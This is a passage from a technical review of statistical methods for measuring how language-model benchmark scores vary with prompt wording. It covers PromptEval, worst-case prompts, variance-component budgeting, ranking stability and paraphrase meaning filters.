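For example, suppose a test has four items and, under one prompt, the model got the first right and the fourth wrong. If the predictions for the other two are 0.73 and 0.50, the estimate is (1 + 0 + 0.73 + 0.50)/4, or 56%.

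Sorting the estimated accuracies for all the prompts gives their distribution and its quantiles. About 5% of the prompts have an accuracy at or below the 5% quantile. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using this quantile as a measure of what an inexperienced user might get, the median as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

On small budgets, the Rasch version can have more parameters than answers. A subject with 100 prompts and 250 items has 350 parameters, but only 200 answers are available. More elaborate versions therefore estimate $\theta_w$ from features of the prompt, such as the number of line breaks or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's content), so that prompts with similar features get similar estimates. There was some reason to doubt this would work, because Sclar and colleagues had found that capital letters,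 for instance, almost never predicted accuracy by themselves, although separators and numbering styles sometimes did.

### Assumptions and tests

The formula assumes that a better prompt is better for every item. In the earlier example, model Y failed a different item under each wording in its second run, and PromptEval could only treat that pattern as chance. The method also assumes that answers in different cells are independent once the prompt and item parameters are known.

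Under these assumptions, Maia Polo and colleagues proved that PromptEval is consistent, meaning that the estimated quantiles converge on the true ones as the numbers of prompts and items grow without limit. The proof requires the formula to be correct and the estimated parameters to approach their true values. The second condition holds under mild assumptions when the number of prompt and item features is fixed, but the Rasch version adds a parameter with every new prompt and item. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error with 100 prompts. When only 2% of the grid is evaluated, the formula supplies 98% of every estimated score, so tests against complete grids are more informative than the theorem.

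Maia Polo and colleagues ran three such tests. They filled complete grids for 15 open models on all 57 MMLU subjects with 100 prompts each, and they reused the LMentry and BIG-bench Hard answers from Mizrahi and colleagues. For each model and task, they hid most of the grid and estimated the distribution from 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells, repeating this with five random selections. To measure error, they sorted the true and estimated accuracies separately from lowest to highest and averaged the gaps between them.

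Every version of PromptEval usually had a much smaller error than plain averaging, and the versions that used prompt features did best. Embeddings worked on all three benchmarks, while hand-chosen features such as line breaks did poorly on LMentry. With the feature-based versions, 200 cells were generally enough to estimate the median accurately, but extreme quantiles needed more. Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates using the equivalent of two to four single-prompt evaluations, or 2% to 4% of a 100-prompt grid. The advantage over averaging shrank when they cut the pool to a fifth of its size.

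The MMLU grids also help explain why people disagree about how much wording matters. Averaged over all 57 subjects, accuracy varied fairly little between prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model under every prompt. Within a single subject, most models' accuracy had an average range of about 10 points across prompts. A prompt that lowers accuracy in one subject may raise it in another, so averaging across subjects hides much of the variation.

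PromptEval estimates how accuracy varies between prompts, not how often the model changes its answer to a particular item.

### Later methods

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) applied a simpler model to the same grids. They record only how many of each prompt's answers were correct, not which items it received. They treat each prompt's true accuracy as a random draw from one smooth distribution, a mixture of up to four Beta curves, and estimate that distribution directly. Over 15 combinations of benchmark and budget, the error was on average 46% lower than for the Rasch-type estimator without prompt features. On MMLU with 300 answers, the error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the Rasch-type estimator.

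An error of 8.5 points is large for a quantity whose typical range is about 10. Assigning a model's average accuracy to every prompt would give an error of at most half the range, or about 5 points. With roughly the compute of one single-prompt evaluation, the simplest form of PromptEval therefore seems to do worse on MMLU than ignoring the differences between prompts. Even 3.7 points is more than a third of the typical range. The version of PromptEval that uses prompt features still beat the new method on BIG-bench Hard and on MMLU with larger evaluation budgets. The newer model does not account for some items being harder than others.

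*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many random prompts a study needs. The method tests one reference model on 100 prompt variants, then finds the smallest number of variants whose mean score and variance nearly always fall within 0.01 of the values for all 100. It works with any kind of score, whereas PromptEval was designed for answers that are right or wrong. The number found with Llama-3.1-8B was a safe estimate for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so using a smaller reference model reduces the computation required. Among five leading models of early 2025, the ranges of scores often overlapped so much that a different choice of prompt could have changed the ranking.

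The tolerance of 0.01 is much stricter for the mean than for the variance. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is only 0.0025, so a variance estimate of zero would pass. The method also compares each subset with the full set of 100 variants, so a subset containing all 100 would match perfectly even if they represented the full range of possible prompts badly.

*N²* (2025) uses data from similar models and tasks to predict how a model's scores on a task vary across prompts, whereas PromptEval treats each model and task separately. *N²* recovered these score distributions with 30% of the model-task combinations missing.

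Other papers study language models that judge other models' answers. PromptEval's formula lets prompts differ only in how favorable they are, but *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also gives each prompt a parameter for how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a small classifier to predict which judgments would stay the same under rewording and used several prompts only for the rest. This cut the average number of calls per judgment from 5 to 1.99.

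None of these methods settles how best to divide a budget between items, wordings and repeated runs, which requires estimates of each variance component.

### Why worst and best scores depend on the number of wordings

Adding wordings can only lower a worst-case score or raise a best-case one. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how quickly this happens. They took requests like those people send to chatbots and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, which people then checked and corrected, giving eleven wordings per request including the original. GPT-4 Turbo judged how likely each answer was to beat the one GPT-4 Turbo had given, so a score of 50 means it judged the two equally good.

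To see the effect of the number of wordings, they took every possible combination of a given size, noted the worst and best score for each request, and averaged the results. These are the figures for Llama-2-70B-chat:

| Number of wordings | Worst | Best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 16.33 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 | 24.49 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 | 33.60 |
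| 10 | 9.93 | 54.11 | 44.18 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 45.48 |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, but a study with two paraphrases per request would report a worst case of about 17, and a study with ten would report about 9. A reader might conclude that the second study had tested a more fragile model.

Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough because the scores change less and less as more are added. But going from five wordings to ten still lowered the worst score by 4.0 points, almost as much as the 4.2-point drop from four to eight, so the scores had not clearly settled. Chance also contributes to the gap between the worst and average scores. If a model samples its answers, the worst of eleven answers to the same prompt will also be below average.

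These worst cases also differ from those of FormatSpread, which applies one layout to the whole test and takes the lowest overall score. Cao and colleagues take the worst wording separately for each request, so a user would get 9.38 only by choosing the worst wording every time.

The range of overall accuracy also depends on the number of prompts. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected range is about 9 points with ten prompts and 15 with a hundred. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten layouts to twenty would widen the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks. Agreement scores fall as prompts are added. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that consistency dropped with each of five paraphrases added one at a time, in both the original order and the reverse.

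The worst wording differs between models, so researchers can't avoid the problem by finding it once and reusing it. Cao and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models, and only about 2% of the worst wordings were the same for all three. Searching for a better or worse layout step by step doesn't work well either. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row to many layouts, and accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order.

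FormatSpread instead searches a fixed pool of layouts with Thompson sampling, which directs most of the testing to the most promising candidates. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each layout, based on the answers so far. To find the best layout, it draws a random value from each range, tests the layout with the highest draw on another batch of items, and repeats. It then searches for the worst layout in the same way, using the lowest draw. With 320 layouts and 51,200 answers, its estimate was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points from dividing the answers equally among the layouts. The estimate covers only those 320 layouts, and a larger pool would probably have a wider spread.

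Quantiles are easier to compare across studies than minimums. The lowest-scoring of $n$ randomly chosen prompts falls, on average, at the $1/(n+1)$ point of the distribution. This is about the 9th percentile for ten prompts and the 1st for a hundred, so the two minimums estimate different quantities. The 5% quantile is the same quantity at either sample size, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without steadily lowering it.

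Ten prompts are still too few to estimate the 5% quantile well, since 60% of such samples would include no prompt from the bottom 5%. The median or the 25% quantile is a safer choice for a small study. Tests with few items also push the outer quantiles apart, because chance errors widen the observed distribution.

### Which prompts the sample stands for

Comparing quantiles also requires the studies to have sampled from the same population of prompts, and they rarely do.

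| Study | What varied | Source of the variants | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Punctuation, spacing, capitals, numbering | Random draws from a hand-written grammar | 10 to 500 per task |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Wording of the instruction | GPT-3.5-Turbo, then human filtering | About 175 or 240 per task |
| Maia Polo and colleagues, on MMLU | Layout of the prompt | Templates based on FormatSpread's approach | 100 per subject |
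| Cao and colleagues | The user's whole request | GPT-4, then human correction | 11 per request, with the original |

In *SEAM*, a benchmark for tasks that involve several documents, Lior, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) randomly draw new instructions, worked examples, document orders and test items for each evaluation. They argue that an experiment should resample anything that isn't supposed to affect the result. This gives a fairer picture of the total uncertainty, but it can't show how much of the spread comes from wording. *DOVE* (2025) offers a much larger pool, with more than 250 million prompt variants and model outputs. It found that including worked examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity, so whether to include them can also change a robustness score.

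PromptEval takes its pool of prompts as given. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of choosing a single prompt becomes one of choosing the pool, although each prompt matters less when there are many. *ReliableEval* treats all prompts with the same meaning as equally likely, though real users surely prefer some wordings to others. Nobody can list all such prompts, so in practice their probabilities depend on the software that generates them.

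The choice of prompt pool can determine the result. Suppose a model scores 70% with ordinary layouts and 40% with odd ones, such as those with double colons. The 5% quantile is 70% if 4 of the pool's 100 prompts have odd layouts, but 40% if 6 do. The model is the same in both cases, and even a perfect estimator would give these two different numbers.

Generated instructions seem to differ from the ones people write for benchmarks. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the original instruction scored higher than the estimated average of its paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, davinci, the average advantage was 21 points. The original instructions may be clearer, or the models may have seen them in training. Removing faulty paraphrases hardly changed the rankings of the open models, so errors in meaning probably don't explain much of the gap, although checking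 meaning is itself difficult.

The right population of prompts depends on how people will use the model. A company that puts one fixed instruction in its product needs to know how that instruction performs, and Sclar and colleagues accept that a single format is enough in that case. For a public chatbot, the relevant population is what its users type. Cao and colleagues point out that real requests often mix the instruction with the question, so varying only a benchmark's instruction covers a small part of the variation. A sample of logged requests would be closer, but those requests also differ in task, so a researcher would still need several wordings of the same request to separate the effect of wording from that of the task.

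## Total evaluation error: dividing a budget among questions, wordings and repeated runs

Suppose a researcher has a budget of 600 answers from a model. They could ask 600 questions in one wording, 200 questions in three wordings, or 200 questions in one wording with three runs each. The best split depends on how much questions, wordings and repeated runs each contribute to the variation in scores. In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, a method for measuring such contributions in tests given to people and planning tests around them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies it to language models under the name total evaluation error.

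In a pilot study, the researcher gives the model a small set of items under every wording, several times each, and estimates the variance components from the answers. In a design study, the researcher then uses a formula to calculate from those components the expected error of a test with any other number of items, wordings and runs, without collecting new answers.

### The design formula

Let $Y_{iwr}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly under wording $w$ in run $r$, and 0 otherwise. The method treats each score as a sum:

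$$Y_{iwr} = \mu + u_i + v_w + z_{iw} + e_{iwr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average accuracy over all items and wordings of the relevant kind. The item effect $u_i$ is how much easier or harder item $i$ is than average, and the wording effect $v_w$ is how much wording $w$ raises or lowers accuracy on every item. The term $z_{iw}$ is any extra effect of wording $w$ on item $i$, and $e_{iwr}$ is chance variation between runs. Each of these four terms averages zero and has its own variance component.

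Now average the scores from $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs. The item effects enter this average as the mean of $N$ independent draws, and a mean of $N$ draws has a variance $N$ times smaller than a single draw. The wording effects enter as a mean of $V$ draws, the item-by-wording effects as a mean of $NV$, and the run effects as a mean of $NVR$. If all these effects are independent of one another, their variances add up:

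$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

The square root of this sum is the standard error of the average score. Adding items does not reduce the second term, and adding runs reduces only the last.

The pilot study uses the same logic in reverse. Repeated runs of one prompt differ only through $e$, so their spread gives the run component. Accuracies under different wordings differ because of $v$, but also because of leftover noise from $z$ and $e$, which the researcher has to subtract. If $a_w$ is the accuracy under wording $w$, then

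$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = \text{Var}(a_w) - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×wording}}}{N} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NR}$$

In practice, statistical software estimates all the variance components together. Messing tested how small a pilot can be by taking 30 items and three wordings from a larger study in which models rated the political leaning of texts. The largest component was the same in the subset as in the full data. The variance projected from the subset was within 6% of the true figure for one scoring method and about 25% too low for the other.

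Messing's full model adds temperature and the choice of language model. It treats both as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately rather than at random. Either can still change which items or wordings do well, so the error includes an item-by-temperature term, which shrinks as $N$ grows, and a wording-by-temperature term, which shrinks as $V$ grows. A study that averages over $M$ language models has two more terms, item-by-model divided by $NM$ and wording-by-model divided by $VM$. With only one language model, these two can't be separated from the item and wording terms.

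Researchers have to decide which of these sources count as error. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, leaves the definition of error to the investigator. It says that no definition is correct for every purpose and that the choice depends mainly on how people will use the scores.

### Spending 600 answers

This example uses invented variance components of 0.15 for items, 0.0004 for wordings, 0.02 for item-by-wording effects and 0.03 for runs. They fit a model with about 72% accuracy and a standard deviation in accuracy of 2 percentage points across wordings. The table shows how much each source adds to the variance of the average score, in units of 0.0001.

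| Design | Items | Wordings | Item × wording | Runs | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 wording, 3 runs | 7.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.036 |
| 200 items, 3 wordings, 1 run | 7.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 0.031 |
| 600 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.027 |

Repeating each prompt is the worst choice here, because the variation between runs contributes very little to the error. Adding new items helps most, but with a single wording, the standard error cannot fall below 0.02, the square root of 0.0004, no matter how many items the test has.

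An ordinary error bar doesn't include the error from using only one wording. A researcher with 600 items and one wording would normally calculate the standard error from the spread of scores across items and get 0.018 instead of 0.027. A 95% confidence interval based on 0.018 would contain the true average only about 81% of the time. With 6,000 items, that would drop to about 41%, because the interval gets narrower while the wording error stays the same. Messing simulated a case in which wording, temperature and the choice of judge model all had effects of similar size. The usual interval contained the true value 42% of the time with 20 items and 7% with 2,000.

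If only the average matters, dividing 600 items into three groups and using a different wording for each is better than any of the three designs in the table. It gives a standard error of 0.022. PromptEval spreads its answers over prompts and items in a similar way. With three separate groups, however, no item appears under two wordings, so the data can't show directly whether the model's answer to an item changes with the wording.

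### Shared instructions and separate paraphrases

The formula applies to a crossed design, in which every item appears under every wording, as with shared instructions. Paraphrases written separately for each question form a nested design, in which each wording belongs to one item. No wording effect is then common to all items, so $v$ and $z$ merge into one paraphrase effect:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{paraphrase}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

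The standard error no longer has a lower limit of 0.02. If the paraphrase component is 0.0204, which is the sum of the two earlier wording components, then 600 items with one paraphrase each give a standard error of 0.018, and adding more items would reduce it further.

Adding items averages out paraphrase effects only if those effects are independent across items. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmark questions usually fail this condition because they come from the same people or process and share a style. Generated paraphrases could have the same problem. If one language model makes every question longer or more formal, that shared change acts like a single instruction applied to all of them, and adding items won't remove its effect.

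Jo and Wilson measure uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement and recalculates the average. It draws each question with all its wordings, so that ten versions of one question don't count as ten independent questions. The spread of the recalculated averages estimates the standard error without separate estimates of the variance components.

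The method suits paraphrases nested within questions. When questions share instructions, it misses the effect of wording because every redrawn sample contains the same instructions. Jo and Wilson took their wordings from Mizrahi and colleagues, who varied the instruction for a whole task. Missing this effect would hardly matter with a couple of hundred instructions per task, but it could matter a lot with three.

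### MMLU and a safety benchmark

Messing tested the approach on 200 MMLU items, with five wordings, three temperatures, three models and eight runs, for a total of 72,000 answers. Differences between items made up about 50% of the variance of single answers, 21% came from models getting different items right, and 20% came from variation between runs. The wording component was 0.5%, which Messing calls negligible.

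A factor that explains little of the variance of single answers can still explain much of the error in an average. In the invented example, wording accounts for 0.2% of the variance of one answer but 55% of the error variance of the 600-item test, because adding items shrinks the other terms but not this one. Similarly, in Messing's figures, the wording component and a further 1.5% for wordings that suited some models better than others together give a standard deviation of about 5 points between wordings for any one model, while the random choice of 200 items adds an error of only about 2 points. However, five wordings are too few to estimate that standard deviation precisely.

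Messing also simulated MMLU tests on limited budgets. The standard strategy, with one wording and one run, stopped improving once it had used all 200 items. The strategy based on the design formula also added items first, then used the rest of its budget for more wordings. At large budgets, its error was about half that of the standard strategy. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

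The results were quite different for AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which other language models judge whether a response is safe. Messing had three judge models rate 141 responses, using five wordings of the judging instruction, three temperatures and eight runs. Disagreement between judges about which responses were safe was the largest source of variance, at 44% of the total. Prompt wording contributed less than 5%. Using one judge instead of three would raise the error variance by 55%, while doubling the number of responses would cut it by 18%.

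A weak judge does not seem to explain the disagreement, since the share rose to 61% when Messing used three leading models as judges on a smaller set of 24 items. Averaging over several judges reduces the effect of these disagreements, but it does not reduce any bias the judges all share.

A language model wrote the alternative wordings in these tests by closely rephrasing an original. Wordings by different researchers would probably vary more, so Messing treats the prompt components as lower bounds.

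### Why robustness needs more wordings and runs per item

Both of Messing's tests measure how precisely a budget estimates an average score. A robustness metric measures the variation that averaging is meant to cancel, so the best design for estimating the average can be useless for measuring robustness. Of the three ways to divide 600 answers, the most precise was 600 items with one wording and one run, which provides no information about robustness.

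*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the model always passes or always fails each task, one run per task gives the exact average for all 4,400 runs. But the researcher can't tell from those 880 results that the average is exact, because a model whose runs disagree could have produced the same results.

They solve this by running 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time and using the number of disagreements to set the width of the confidence interval. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, they compared this method with picking the same number of runs (1,100) uniformly at random. Their intervals were narrower on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

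To measure sensitivity to wording, a study needs at least two wordings per item and usually repeated runs. With the invented components, the model would get an item right under one wording and wrong under another about 10% of the time, or $2 \times (0.0004 + 0.02 + 0.03)$. But two runs of the same prompt would also differ 6% of the time, or $2 \times 0.03$. A study with one run per wording might attribute the whole 10% to wording. With two runs per wording, it could estimate the 6% and subtract it.

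With a budget of 600 answers, this would allow 150 items with two wordings and two runs each. Measuring robustness this way would make the estimate of average accuracy less precise, with a standard error of 0.036 compared with 0.027 for the most precise of the three original designs.

Another problem with the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings is that short tests inflate it. Its true value in the example is 2 points, but with one run per prompt, the researcher should expect to measure about 2.5 points with 200 items and 3.7 with 50, unless they subtract the noise with the formula above.

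More items reduce that inflation but can't make up for too few wordings. If accuracies are normally distributed across wordings and their standard deviation is estimated at 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation is about 1.0 to 12.6 points with three wordings and 1.4 to 3.7 with ten. Averaging over three wordings instead of one removes two-thirds of the wording variance from the score, but three wordings are barely enough to estimate that variance.

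Researchers who only want the overall pattern across tasks can run each task just a few times. Tironi and colleagues also applied their mixture model, which estimates how success rates are distributed over tasks, to repeated runs. With five runs per task, its estimates of success over repeated attempts closely followed a reference based on 80 runs. Five runs are still too few to measure the success rate on any one task precisely.

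### Do rankings repeat?

Some errors cancel when a researcher compares models. If every model gets the same wording and it lowers all their scores by 2 points, their order doesn't change. Only effects that favor some models over others can change it. The generalizability coefficient measures how reliable a ranking is:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

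Here $\sigma^2_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the real differences between the models, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ includes only the errors that can change their order. The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports this coefficient for 22 benchmarks of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The choice of scaffold can affect scores much as the choice of wording can. The coefficients were between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of particular model-scaffold combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, which should hold for other scaffolds too.

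The nine benchmarks in the main data set each used only two or three scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the coefficients for ranking models by at most about 0.10.

Hardy and colleagues ranked success rates. The same coefficient could show whether a robustness metric ranks models consistently, but a researcher would need to compute the metric on several separate sets of wordings for each model.

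Prompt rankings are less stable than they appear. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* compared 20 handwritten prompts on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three small open models. Its five seeds only determined which 50, 100 or 200 items went into the test. Decoding was greedy, so the results don't cover variation from sampling the models' outputs. For pairs of seeds, the table gives the average Spearman correlation between their rankings and how often both seeds gave the same best prompt.

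| Model and benchmark | ρ, 50 items | ρ, 100 items | ρ, 200 items | Same best prompt, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 20% |
| Phi, MMLU | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 30% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 10% |

The correlations rise with the number of items, in some cases almost exactly as generalizability theory predicts. Quadrupling the items divides the error variance by four. For Mistral on MMLU, a correlation of 0.28 with 50 items should therefore rise to about 0.61 with 200, and the study found 0.60. But a different prompt ranked best with each of the five seeds on that test. The paper describes rankings on MMLU as more stable than those on GSM8K, although its figures show this only for Qwen.

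The study also compared its cautious rule, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty before picking a prompt, with picking the prompt that had the highest average accuracy. In a leave-one-seed-out test, each rule picked a prompt using four of the five seeds, and the study measured that prompt's accuracy on the items from the fifth. The test left out each seed once.

Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and test size, the cautious rule did better than the simple average in six, worse in four and equally well in eight. Its largest gain was for Qwen on 50 mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2% but had a standard deviation of more than 12 points across the held-out seeds. On GSM8K, the cautious rule did worse in two of the nine cases, although the paper reports that it consistently matched or beat the simple average there.

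These mixed results make sense if the leading prompts are nearly equal, as the paper suggests. Which one ranks first is then mostly luck, but picking the wrong one lowers performance only slightly. The held-out items came from the same benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how well a chosen prompt would work on a different distribution.

### How many prompts and runs are enough

Kishore's November 2026 tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives some of the most specific advice. In its worked example, three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English. Each model grades every request five times with each of four wordings of the grading instructions.

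Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed closely, with a typical Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the generalizability coefficient of a single grade was only 0.74 when differences between wordings and models counted as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78. Four wordings with one run each raised it to 0.84, and two wordings with two models, also four grades, raised it to 0.88.

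Kishore simulated all the data from variances chosen in advance, so these numbers illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real models. The simulation also included a bias toward longer answers, which the reliability checks didn't detect. Kishore found it only by comparing the models' grades with those of human raters and checking whether the difference varied with answer length.

The tutorial recommends six to ten paraphrases that two experts have confirmed are equivalent, because four wordings give a very imprecise estimate of the variance component. In the example, the estimate was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. For a pilot, Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs, but warns that 95% intervals based on so few wordings may contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time.

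NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy affects how to spend a budget. For benchmark accuracy, the item term drops out of the design formula because the items are fixed. In the example with 200 items, using three wordings instead of three runs would reduce the standard error from 0.023 to 0.015. For generalized accuracy, the item term stays, and the same change would reduce the standard error only from 0.036 to 0.031.

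NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, doesn't recommend a number of prompts or runs, but it says that more runs per item make estimates of generalized accuracy more precise. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about formal logic, but their results on individual questions were more consistent on the penguin task. NIST's split has no separate term for wording, whereas Brittlebench, a later case, uses a two-part split that covers prompt changes.

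For an average score, three to five wordings are probably enough in most cases, and any remaining budget should usually go to new items. For a robustness metric, Kishore's six to ten wordings are a sensible minimum, along with at least two runs of each prompt on a sample of items. Even with ten wordings, the true standard deviation across wordings could be nearly twice the estimate. These numbers assume that every wording leaves the task unchanged.

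## Same Question, Different Answers: checking that paraphrases keep the meaning

A paraphrase that changes the question can make a robust model look fragile. Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland did more than most researchers to prevent this. They paraphrased questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH-500. They put every paraphrase through three automatic filters before testing 13 models.

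### Three filters and what they let through

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or about tone, such as formal or casual.

The first filter removes near copies. It divides the number of words the paraphrase shares with the original by the length of the shorter text, and rejects the paraphrase if the result is 0.8 or more.

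| Candidate | Shared words | Overlap | Result | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which river runs through the city of Turin? | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | Rejected | Yes |
| What is the name of the river that passes through Turin? | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | Kept | Yes |
| Which river rises near the city of Turin? | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Kept | No |

The filter doesn't protect meaning, but without it a study may measure very little because the paraphrases may barely differ from the original questions. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, notes that a model asked simply to paraphrase a question repeats it almost word for word. A limit of 0.9 would let in more light edits, which probably change few answers, so the measured sensitivity would fall. A limit of 0.5 would force heavier rewriting, which would raise the measured sensitivity partly by changing the meaning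 more often. Long mathematics problems are especially hard to reword enough because a faithful paraphrase has to keep all the names and numbers.

Next, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions have the same meaning. It also wrote the paraphrases, so a misunderstanding that led to a bad paraphrase could also keep it from detecting the error. GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the 13 models tested, and its answers changed least often on both mathematics benchmarks in the main results, which exclude runs with a special reasoning mode turned on. It may be unusually steady, but the result may also reflect its earlier removal of paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning.

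The last filter uses a language model called BART to score how likely it is that one text implies the other, and requires a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. Checking both directions matters because "the shop sold 20 tickets" implies "the shop sold at least 20 tickets", but not the reverse. A higher cutoff would remove more questions whose meaning had changed, but also more that kept the meaning in unusual wording. The remaining questions might then be the ones language models handle most easily, which would make the tested models look more consistent.

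This version of BART learned the task from MNLI, which McCoy and colleagues also used to train their 100 copies of BERT. Many of those copies judged that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer". BART may do better, and the overlap limit would reject that pair because the sentences share every word. But "The attorney paid the physician a visit" also reverses who visited whom, and it could pass the limit because it shares few words with the original.

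Faghih and colleagues tried stricter judges but report no other settings for the two numerical thresholds. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) show how to choose such thresholds using human labels. Annotators labeled 4,452 paraphrases, and the researchers picked the cutoffs that gave the highest F1 score against those labels. F1 balances precision (the share of paraphrases accepted by the filter that humans also accept) and recall (the share of paraphrases that humans accept that the filter keeps).

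Even with tuned cutoffs, precision ranged from 93% for changes to a formal style down to 43% for switches between active and passive. The other 57% had not necessarily changed in meaning, because a paraphrase could also fail by sounding unnatural or ignoring the instructions. Active-passive switches produced one of the largest effects in the study, a fall of nearly 12% in one model's accuracy on abstract algebra, and faulty paraphrases may have caused some of it. The annotators also often disagreed. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.92 for one set of preposition changes but only 0.16 for one set of synonym changes.

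*RoParQ* filters questions by a model's answers instead of checking that the paraphrases keep the meaning. It had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer three wordings of each question, with the options in eight different orders. It kept a question only if the model was right in all eight orders for exactly one or two of the wordings. Paraphrases that change the meaning tend to produce this pattern, so the filter raises their share. It kept about 39% of the mathematics questions. If 5% of the original questions had a paraphrase that changed the meaning, and the filter kept 90% of the affected ones, they would make up about 12% of the final set. The filter also biases the benchmark against the model used for filtering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did have the worst consistency score on both halves of the benchmark.

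### Small changes in accuracy, larger changes in individual answers

Faghih and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, as well as open models as small as 0.6 billion parameters. Average accuracy over all wordings usually differed from accuracy on the original wording by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3.

Changes on individual questions were more common. The study labels each answer "correct" or "incorrect", with "not attempted" as a third option on the two factual benchmarks. In the table, "changed label" is the share of questions whose most common label across wordings differed from the label for the original wording. "Conflicting labels" is the share of questions that received at least two different labels across wordings.

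| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, all wordings | Changed label | Conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

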